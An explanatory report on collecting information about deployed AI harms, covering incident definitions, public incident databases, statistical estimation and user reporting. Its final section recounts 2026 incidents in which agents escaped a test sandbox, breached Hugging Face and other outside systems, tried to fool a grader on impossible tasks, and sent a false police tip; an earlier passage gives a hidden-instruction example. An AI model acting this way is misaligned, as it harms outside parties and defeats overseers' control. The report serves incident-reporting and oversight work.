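# Collecting and sharing information on the effects of deployed AI: what is missing and what other industries offer

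## What information about deployed AI is needed, and who holds it?

Organisations deploy an AI system when they put it to real use, for instance in a public chatbot or in software that sorts job applications. From then on the system has good and bad effects on people, which someone could in principle observe. Aviation, medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill have spent decades building ways to collect such observations and learn from them, but the equivalents for AI are at an early stage. Much of the difficulty is that different parties hold different parts of the information and often have little reason to combine them.

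Many parties can be involved in a single decision, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a letting agency subscribes to a product that screens rental applicants. The product is built around an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser. The agent looks up each applicant's credit history and court records and recommends acceptance or rejection. The agency nearly always follows the recommendation. The agent mistakes one applicant for someone of the same name whom a court once evicted, and the applicant loses the flat.

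The developer built and trained the model behind the screening product. The host, a cloud company, runs that model on its servers. The deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use in a product or service, is the software firm that wrote the screening product. The letting agency is the user. The applicant is the affected person, who has no dealings with the developer, host or deployer and may never learn that AI played a part. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes much the same roles. One company can fill several of them. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and runs the application, whereas Mistral develops Mistral Large and Microsoft hosts it.

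### Why tests before release fall short

Developers usually test models before release by setting them tasks and scoring the answers. Such a test probably would not have caught the mix-up over names, because the developer did not know that a software firm would connect the model to court records, let alone how messy those records are. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) make the general point in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that risk comes from use, and that tools others add later can extend what a system does in ways nobody predicted. Two AI systems may also interact. If the applicant had used an AI assistant to fill in the form, the outcome would have depended on a combination neither developer had tested.

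Some effects appear only when a system is widely used. A person whom one landlord confuses with someone else can rent elsewhere, but if most rental agencies in a city use the same screening product, that person will face the same error at each of them. Stein and colleagues raise this concern about CV screening, where many employers sharing a few systems could end up discriminating in the same way. Tests like high-school exam questions, which Stein and Dunlop mention, cannot detect such effects.

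These arguments about how AI systems work show why better tests alone would still miss some harms, since testers can only try the conditions they think of. Neither work counts the harms that tests have missed, so they do not show how large the gap is.

### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort what one would want to know after release into three kinds.

The first type is model integration and usage information, which covers which businesses build on which models, in which industries and places, and how heavily. Useful figures would include how many times a model runs per month in each sector and how many minutes per month it is out of service. The host has these figures because every request passes through its machines. A regulator could use them to see that most courts or power companies in a country depend on one model, and plan for its failure. In 2024 governments had to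 rely on surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses about AI, and outsiders had to rely on estimates of web traffic. Hosts chose to keep the figures private, partly to protect customers' privacy and partly because competitors could use them to find gaps in the market. Other sectors have chosen to share data. British payment companies, for example, send anonymised data to the Office for National Statistics.

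Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. A cloud provider still hosts the model if a business runs it on a rented server, but when thousands of people run it on their own machines, nobody, including the developer, has a record of total use.

Application usage information covers what happens inside a product, including what people ask for, which tools an agent uses and what complaints users send in. The software firm in the tenancy case holds most of this. The host processes the same text, but its customers expect it not to look, so it may do no more than scan it automatically for abuse. A developer that leaves hosting to others may see none of it. Researchers have obtained chat logs by asking people to donate them, but this skews the sample, because people who know that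 others will read their chats are not typical users. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of private conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They note an argument for confining such monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

The last kind is information on incidents and impacts, from a single wrongful rejection to a change in employment or in trust in elections. Companies often lack this information. The software firm knows that its agent rejected the applicant but not that the applicant spent the next month on a friend's sofa, and the applicant doesn't know that an agent was involved. Doctors, journalists, courts and statistical offices each see some of the consequences, usually with nothing to indicate that AI played a part. Companies do hold one valuable set of figures, on the requests they refuse and the accounts they close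 for misuse. One problem with requiring companies to publish these figures, Stein and colleagues point out, is that a company that looks less hard for misuse will have less to report.

Each kind of information is of limited use without the others. Two hundred complaints about the screening product would indicate a serious problem if it had screened 2,000 applicants, but if it had screened two million, they could mean either that errors are rare or that few affected people complain. The software firm has the number screened, while the complaints go elsewhere. The word "interconnected" in the title of the paper by Stein and colleagues refers to linking information on harms to information on use, and linking both to a remedy.

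### Incident, near miss, flaw, control incident

An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, or a loss of control over the system, but did not. If a clerk at the letting agency had spotted the wrong date of birth and overruled the agent, that would have been a near miss. A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet, such as the agent's tendency to confuse people who share a name.

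*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes four successive steps: a hazard in the system, a situation in which that hazard meets the outside world, a near miss, and a harm event. These steps differ in who can discover them. The first two are flaws, and finding them before they do damage takes deliberate testing. Near misses and harm events can be noticed through their effects, though someone must still connect those effects to an AI system.

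Wei and Heim reported in July 2025 that the field had no agreed definition of "incident". They count near misses as incidents. The most influential attempt at a definition is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It reserves "incident" for actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls anything that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", which includes both near misses and flaws.

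The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that collects and edits submissions from volunteers, uses a broader definition. It counts as an incident any "alleged" harm or near miss that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment, and calls a harm that has yet to occur or come to light an "issue". Two people who had worked on the database were in the group that developed the OECD's definitions, according to their employer, the Digital Safety Research Institute, but the two sets of definitions still differ. The most important difference is the word "alleged", which lets the database list a case before anyone has proved it.

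The newest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance issued in October by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI, under an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September, though some still write AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).) The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set, whether or not anybody outside is affected. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The breach need not involve hacking; an unauthorised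 payment or an email to a stranger can qualify. Actions that result from an attacker's manipulation don't count as uninstructed. For example, if an applicant hid a line in a payslip telling the agent to approve the application, and the agent obeyed, the guidance would treat the approval as an instructed action.

Applied to four versions of the tenancy case, the definitions come apart:

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | NIST, NSA and CISA |
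|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rejects the wrong person | Incident if the rejection breaches a protected right; otherwise doubtful | Incident | Outside the definition, since the agent kept to its task |
| A clerk notices the mix-up and overrules the agent | Hazard | Incident | Outside |
| A tester finds the flaw before anyone uses the product | Hazard | Issue | Outside |
| The agent, uninstructed, uses a password it has found to open a closed court database | Hazard, or incident if it breaches a protected right | Incident if somebody alleges harm or near harm | Control incident |

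Two people counting "AI incidents" in the same month could therefore reach very different totals. The American definition also leaves out most of what goes wrong for tenants and patients. It suits its main audience, organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, who would be alarmed if an agent escaped its limits even without hurting anyone. Laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly still.

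### From event to lesson

Knowing about an event helps only if someone changes something as a result. Before that can happen, people have to detect the event, record it, report it, triage the report, investigate, share the findings and decide on a correction. In the tenancy case, any of these steps can fail.

Detection fails first, because a wrong rejection looks the same as a correct one. The applicant gets a polite email and assumes that someone else had a better salary. The agency lets the flat within the week and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

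If the applicant persists in asking for reasons and learns of an eviction that never happened, tracing the error requires a record of how the agent reached its recommendation. The software firm may have stored the recommendation without details such as which court page the agent opened and which version of the model it ran on. In that case, nobody can reconstruct the error, and running the agent again may not reproduce it.

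People mostly complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. The applicant will likewise write to the letting agency. If the agency only apologises, neither the software firm nor the developer will learn of the complaint.

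If a report does reach somebody with the power to act, that person must triage it, and one lost flat will rank low beside a death. The flat may be one of several thousand lost the same way, but finding that out requires usage data that the recipient probably lacks. An investigator who takes the case has to find out whether the fault lay in the model, the software firm's instructions to it, the court's data or the agency's habit of never checking. Four organisations hold the evidence, and at least three of them have reason to worry about liability.

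Suppose the investigation succeeds and the software firm makes its agent compare dates of birth. Other firms' screening products built on the same model may have the same flaw, but those firms will learn of it only if someone shares the finding in a form they can use. The fix may also be incomplete. Wei and Heim observe that a software company can often patch a security hole, whereas the faults of AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. Somebody therefore has to check afterwards that the error rate fell, and should also review earlier rejections, since the stubborn applicant was probably not the only victim. Safety researchers in older industries have developed methods for these later stages, but Wei and Heim judge that such methods are not yet mature in AI.

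### Seven design choices

Reporting systems are meant to keep this chain intact, and they differ widely. Wei and Heim reviewed the literature on nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and pharmaceuticals, and derived seven choices that anyone setting up a system has to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, to prevent future harm; or accountability, to hold somebody responsible for past harm |
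| Who submits and who receives reports | Members of the public, users, third parties such as doctors or testers, employees, companies or governments may submit; companies, public agencies or independent databases may receive |
| Type of incident | Safety (harm to people, property or the environment); rights (breaches of legal, civil or human rights); security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
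| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory with penalties for silence |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential, so that only a few trusted people know who reported; or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, an audit or investigation, or regulatory action such as a fine |

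These choices depend on one another. A housing regulator that wants to punish unlawful rejections would take reports of actual harm from tenants, keep their names confidential and have the power to fine. That system would not suit an engineer at the software firm who has noticed that the agent confuses people who share a name and wants other firms to know. The engineer needs a recipient that has no power to punish and is interested in flaws and near misses, and probably needs anonymity. It is difficult to serve both purposes in one system, because the prospect of a fine deters people like the engineer from openly reporting problems that others could learn from.

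Proposals for AI reporting systems have often left these choices open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles that discussed or proposed such systems and found that only three addressed all seven points. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory, and 13 did not specify who would submit the reports, who would receive them, or both.

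## What do public incident databases and reports from the public capture, and what do they miss?

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from lists that volunteers, researchers and the OECD compile from the news. Sean McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoped that companies and governments would add their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that after eight years they mostly have not. Anyone who uses the lists therefore needs to know how a news story gets onto them.

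### How four trackers build their lists

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in links. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover the foreign press. Human editors then decide whether each story describes a distinct incident, and they group articles about the same event under one entry. Occasionally an entry covers several related events that the press treated as one story. The database held 1,460 incidents in about May 2026. Its entry numbers had reached 1697 by September, but they are labels and not a count. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor helped to found, runs the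 database and asks readers for donations.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It covers controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found an entry reporting that scientific journals had published papers with AI-written introductions, which would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, drew 1,478 entries from the repository.

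The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The clustering works within a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to a story a month later, when a lawsuit begins, the monitor may record a second event. In about May 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

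The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. A language model can do this automatically, using categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which catalogues risks listed in earlier frameworks. The tracker makes the entries easier to search, but it collects no incidents itself, so any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

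The lists overlap, so adding up their totals would count some incidents more than once. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three lists with independently collected entries (the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor) as they stood in early September 2026. They first removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They joined records that shared an article, and used a language model to compare the remaining records that had similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other. They told the model to keep doubtful records apart, since "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This left 9,001 incidents since January 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The 6,129 figure is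 a third below the monitor's own count of incidents a few months earlier.

### What the news leaves out

An event enters a database only if somebody detects and reports it, and a contributor or software then finds the report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the cases most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI, with a vocal, English-speaking victim. Their example of a case that would be missed is a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The case of the tenant who lost a flat because of a mix-up over names would go unrecorded too.

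Agarwal and Nene measured some of this tilt in data from May 2024, when the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC 905. The United States accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents and the United Kingdom for 6.5%. India, with about four times the population of the United States, accounted for 2.3%. The AI Incident Database had no field for country, but its biggest sources were the *Guardian* (143 reports), the *Verge* (95) and the *New York Times* (94).

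Four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a topic that one person happens to be reading about can look like a trend. In September 2026, two of the five newest entries on the database's front page concerned American police officers who had used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women, but a local television station had reported one officer's arrest in October 2022.

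The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC were hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene found that they shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. The AI Incident Database recorded who had been harmed, which AIAAIC did not record in the same way, while AIAAIC recorded countries and sectors. Other software could not query either database directly, so researchers had to download a weekly snapshot of the first and a spreadsheet of the second. AIAAIC showed its data on harms only to premium members. Shared report formats would fix the mismatch between fields but would not broaden the range of sources.

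Newspapers in different countries also emphasize different AI risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that how often the press wrote about each type of risk differed significantly between countries, except for privacy and security. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), cited in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), found that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. The ratio for AI incidents may be quite different, but a list that draws mainly on the American and British press will have some bias of this sort.

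Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposite effects. Excitement about AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is much larger, but this is a suspicion not based on measurement. The date under which a database lists an incident can also be much later than the start of the harm. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter had gaps of more than 485 days.

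Database entries often lack the facts an engineer would want. Criminals and other malicious users were behind 3,828 of the 9,001 merged incidents, and in 1,706 of those, Allmendinger and colleagues could not identify any organisation that had built or deployed the AI. Companies that file reports with the US securities regulator were involved in 1,901 incidents but reported fewer than 2% of them themselves. Little is also known about how companies fix their systems after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues searched 9,705 articles, one for each entry in the three databases, and found some response to the incident in 6,902. But the press mostly learns about lawsuits, regulators' orders and public statements, and companies usually don't disclose that they have retrained a model or changed how they monitor it.

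Finally, the lists don't record how much AI systems are used, so we can't calculate a rate of incidents per use from them. The AI Incident Database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,460 in about May 2026. The rise could be due to more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, and we can't tell from the entries how much each contributed.

Entries also vary in how much harm they describe. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 also concerned one person, but others summarised warnings about large numbers of users, so the model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the growth in use from other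 sources and concluded that the number of harmful conversations had grown, but more slowly than use. Counting entries alone would not have suggested this, though the conclusion relies on rough substitutes for the true figures.

### A check against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based list of incidents with a nearly complete count. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to test the AI Incident Database. The paper's methods come from public health, where agencies have long had to act on late and incomplete counts of disease.

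Researchers compared the monthly counts of 75 self-driving incidents in the database with California's monthly collision counts. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The database could still show trends if the press covered a steady fraction of collisions, because the two series would rise and fall together. But their correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that the series moved in perfect step and 0 that they had no linear relation. Shifting one series by a few months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which could still be due to chance.

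Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, as an epidemiologist might do with an outbreak. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to a harm that is rare and under control. They did this once with the database's figures and once with the state's. The two versions put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses such agreement as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

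(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean full agreement. The database listed no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month. The state's records also show shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that do not appear in the database.

The mismatch arises partly because the two sources count different incidents. The database's series appears to include Teslas with a human driver in charge and some crashes outside California, and news reports rarely cover the minor collisions that companies must report to the state. But someone with only the database could not have known which changes it missed.

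The mileage figures made it possible to calculate an incident rate, which the database alone cannot provide. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed level while the number per million miles fell. This is weak evidence that the cars became safer, because a trend of that size would appear about 27% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

Nobody has a measure of use like mileage for deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or speech that imitate real people, because anyone can run the software in private. Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars, or bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, and also adjusted for how often people searched for the word "deepfake". After these adjustments, the level of deepfake incidents in the database, which holds 296 of them, rose in March 2022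 and stayed higher, a year before the raw count surged. Stars measure interest in a program rather than the number of fakes people make with it, and Abraham and colleagues present the result as describing reporting rather than risk.

As a remedy, they propose that panels of experts judge which phase a harm has reached, using the database as one of several sources. To test this, they read the self-driving entries and picked out the turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after an accident in October 2023. Because they had already seen the state's figures, a fair test would need experts who had not.

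Journalists want statements about trends that the data can hardly support. In early 2026 the database's blog stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian*, relying on that post, reported that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Abraham and colleagues treat the episode as a reason to be careful about such claims, though McGregor, one of those colleagues, elsewhere lists it among the database's achievements.

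### Estimating what nobody recorded

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. If the first list has n1 entries, the second has n2, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

This example uses invented figures because the merged total of 2,872 for the AI Incident Database and AIAAC doesn't show how many incidents they share. Suppose list A has 1,000 incidents, list B has 800, and 400 are on both. List A then includes half of B's incidents. If it also includes half of all incidents, its 1,000 entries imply a total of 2,000, which matches the formula (1,000 × 800 / 400). The two lists together contain 1,400 different incidents, so 600 would be missing from both.

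This works only if an incident on list B is no more likely than any other to be on list A. Lists that draw on the same newspapers break that condition. Suppose there were really 10,000 incidents, the press covered 2,000 of them, and A's 1,000 and B's 800 were drawn independently from those 2,000. The lists would again share about 400 incidents, and the formula would again give 2,000. That is an estimate of how many incidents reached the press, and it would be the same if another 80,000 had gone unreported. If the two lists had sampled all 10,000 incidents evenly, they would have shared only about 80. Common sources increase the overlap, m, and because the formula divides by m, the estimate comes out too low.

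Copying between lists also makes m, the number of incidents on both lists, too large and the estimate too low. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. If a researcher fails to notice that two entries describe the same event, m is too small and the estimate too high. Better matching can reduce that error, but it can't add incidents that the press never covered.

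Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged dataset of aviation accidents, dropped a planned estimate of this kind because the dataset already included the lists meant to check it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more elaborate version, which allows for some incidents being likely to reach several reporting channels at once. It estimates that 53% to 72% of fatal incidents are on record, but warns that some dependence between the channels may remain. A useful second list of AI incidents would have to come from a source other than the news.

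### Reports from the people affected

People who use AI systems or are affected by their decisions are one source of information about the systems' effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained on Twitter that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered these accounts, but OpenAI took no step comparable to withdrawing the update.

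Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, acknowledge that the delusions were probably harder to fix than the flattery. But they suspect it also mattered that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem, and that flattery made for funny screenshots. Many serious faults affect few people and don't make funny screenshots.

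They propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to do the counting deliberately. Unlike in an incident database, every report concerns the same named system. One use of such reports is to find groups that a system harms more than others, and Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) had earlier developed a statistical method for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

For the product that screens rental applicants, an administrator, perhaps a tenants' charity, first decides who may report, such as anyone who applied for a flat through the product. Applicants who believe it treated them unfairly then send in a report, which only has to include the groups they belong to, such as their age band. The administrator also needs to know what share of all applicants each group makes up. The test starts by assuming that the product treats no group worse than the rest. As reports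 arrive, the administrator checks whether any group's share of the reports is larger than its share of applicants. If the excess becomes too large for chance to explain, the administrator acts, for example by gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

Suppose people over 60 make up 20% of applicants but send 40 of the first 100 reports. Chance alone would almost never produce such a gap, but people over 60 may simply be more likely to complain. If they were twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, they would send about 33 of the 100 reports on average, and 40 would not be unusual. The administrator therefore has to decide beforehand how much groups may differ in their readiness to report, and count only an excess beyond what that difference would explain. The 2025 method builds this assumption into its test. It also accounts for repeated checks, because someone who checks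 after every report will eventually see a large gap by chance. The test sets its threshold so that the risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often the administrator checks.

The approach is related to the signal detection that drug regulators use on reports of side effects, and it partly avoids the problem of the missing denominator. The charity doesn't need to know how many people the product has screened, only what share of applicants belongs to each group. The software firm knows these shares or could find them out, and an outsider might estimate them from a census.

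Reports can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a product that writes up medical appointments. Researchers grouped similar comments and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on a scribe that, in 2026, falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. That entry shows that a scribe can invent a fact, but many reports on the same product are needed to learn when it tends to do so. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

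Such a scheme would be open to abuse. Suppose that people over 60 had sent 20 of 100 reports, exactly the share expected of them, and that a campaign group then persuaded 25 more of them to file false reports. Their share would rise from 20% to 36% (45 of 125). A company could also hide a real difference by encouraging reports from everyone else. The test protects against false alarms only if its assumption about how readily people report holds, and an organised campaign would violate that assumption.

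Administrators can guard against misleading reports by checking a sample, or by asking for a chat transcript or an application number. They could also pay for reports that prove correct, although this may attract people who care about little besides the money. Checking reports usually requires the system's records. A developer that runs its own reporting scheme has these records, but it can ignore or hide unwelcome results. A charity lacks the records and often lacks lasting funds. Even when outsiders find a problem, they may never learn whether it led to a change. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had volunteers report YouTube recommendations that they regretted watching, and found that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm. Because reports can easily mislead, it makes sense to treat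 them as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

Missing reports may do more damage than false ones. Some people will find reporting too much trouble, and others will not know that they can. The scheme would work for the rejected tenant only if the rejection letter named the product and gave an address for complaints.

### Models that nobody watches

Reporting about a named system is even harder when the model is open-weight, because the developer cannot monitor private copies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) bases its case for independent reporting largely on this problem. The paper was an October 2026 response to New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of models that take the most money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in bringing a model into use, including hosts, deployers and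 the makers of agents. They would also judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and what tools it has, instead of by the computing power used to train it.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models which anyone can download and run locally could power a worm that changes its strategy with each device it reaches. This was a demonstration of what such models make possible, not evidence of harm that has happened. A criminal who built a similar worm would need no account with any developer, and no developer would receive a record of the attack. The victims and the security firms they called in would hold most of the evidence.

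Matias and Zhang add that the law gives some companies reason to avoid reporting. They ask for systems that make reporting easy and for strict rules on conflicts of interest. An independent body could accept a report from a victim who knows only what happened, then ask the agent's host or maker which model it was running. If the attacker ran the model on a private machine, the body may have no one to ask.

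## Why do developers learn of incidents late, and what records are missing?

Even a developer that runs its own model on its own machines can fail to notice what the model is doing. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic interfered with outsiders' computer systems although nobody had told them to. The table gives the dates of five of these incidents.

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Affected party notified | Public |
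|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Unclear | About a month before notification | By 23 September | By 23 September |
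| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Nearly two months before Google made it public | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 October |
| Anthropic's Claude filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site | May and August | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Claude sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

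The Hugging Face dates come mostly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and from a talk by OpenAI, which Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) presents as a chronology. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports OpenAI's 21 July admission. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) covers the two Anthropic cases, and Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) covers the Medicare and Gemini cases.

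The delays had different causes. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened, and then told the police fairly quickly. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but chose to wait a month before telling the Australian government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Google told the public about Gemini only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

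At least four of the five incidents happened during tests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, host and operator, so one company held nearly all the records of what its agents had done. Incidents are much easier to discover under these conditions than at a letting agency or hospital using a product built on somebody else's model.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. These researchers are well placed to guess, but nobody has the records needed to count the escapes.

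### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI missed several warning signs, or failed to act on them, before its agents reached Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The company tests agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May the company saw models getting out of the sandbox and let the run continue.

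The most obvious warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and fixed the weakness it had found. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents that it had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages again.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion within days and did much of the work with its own AI tools. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had carried out the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company could not name the language model behind the agents or tell whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

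OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day of the disclosure, to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July it found that agents had compromised part of its own infrastructure. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were the intruders, nine days after the attack began and about eight weeks after the first warnings.

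OpenAI already had the right kind of monitoring. Its technical report says that the guardrails on the products it sells would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. METR did not test this claim, but it thinks the filters that OpenAI deliberately switched off for these tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of the explanation for what happened.

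### What outside investigators could establish

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

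OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier episodes during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, and how it had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. So the most detailed outside account of the incident does not examine why OpenAI took so long to find out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it marked the gap. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting choices.

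Within those limits, it found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received a test task that was impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to fool the software they believed would grade their work.

OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR relied on this copy and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set.

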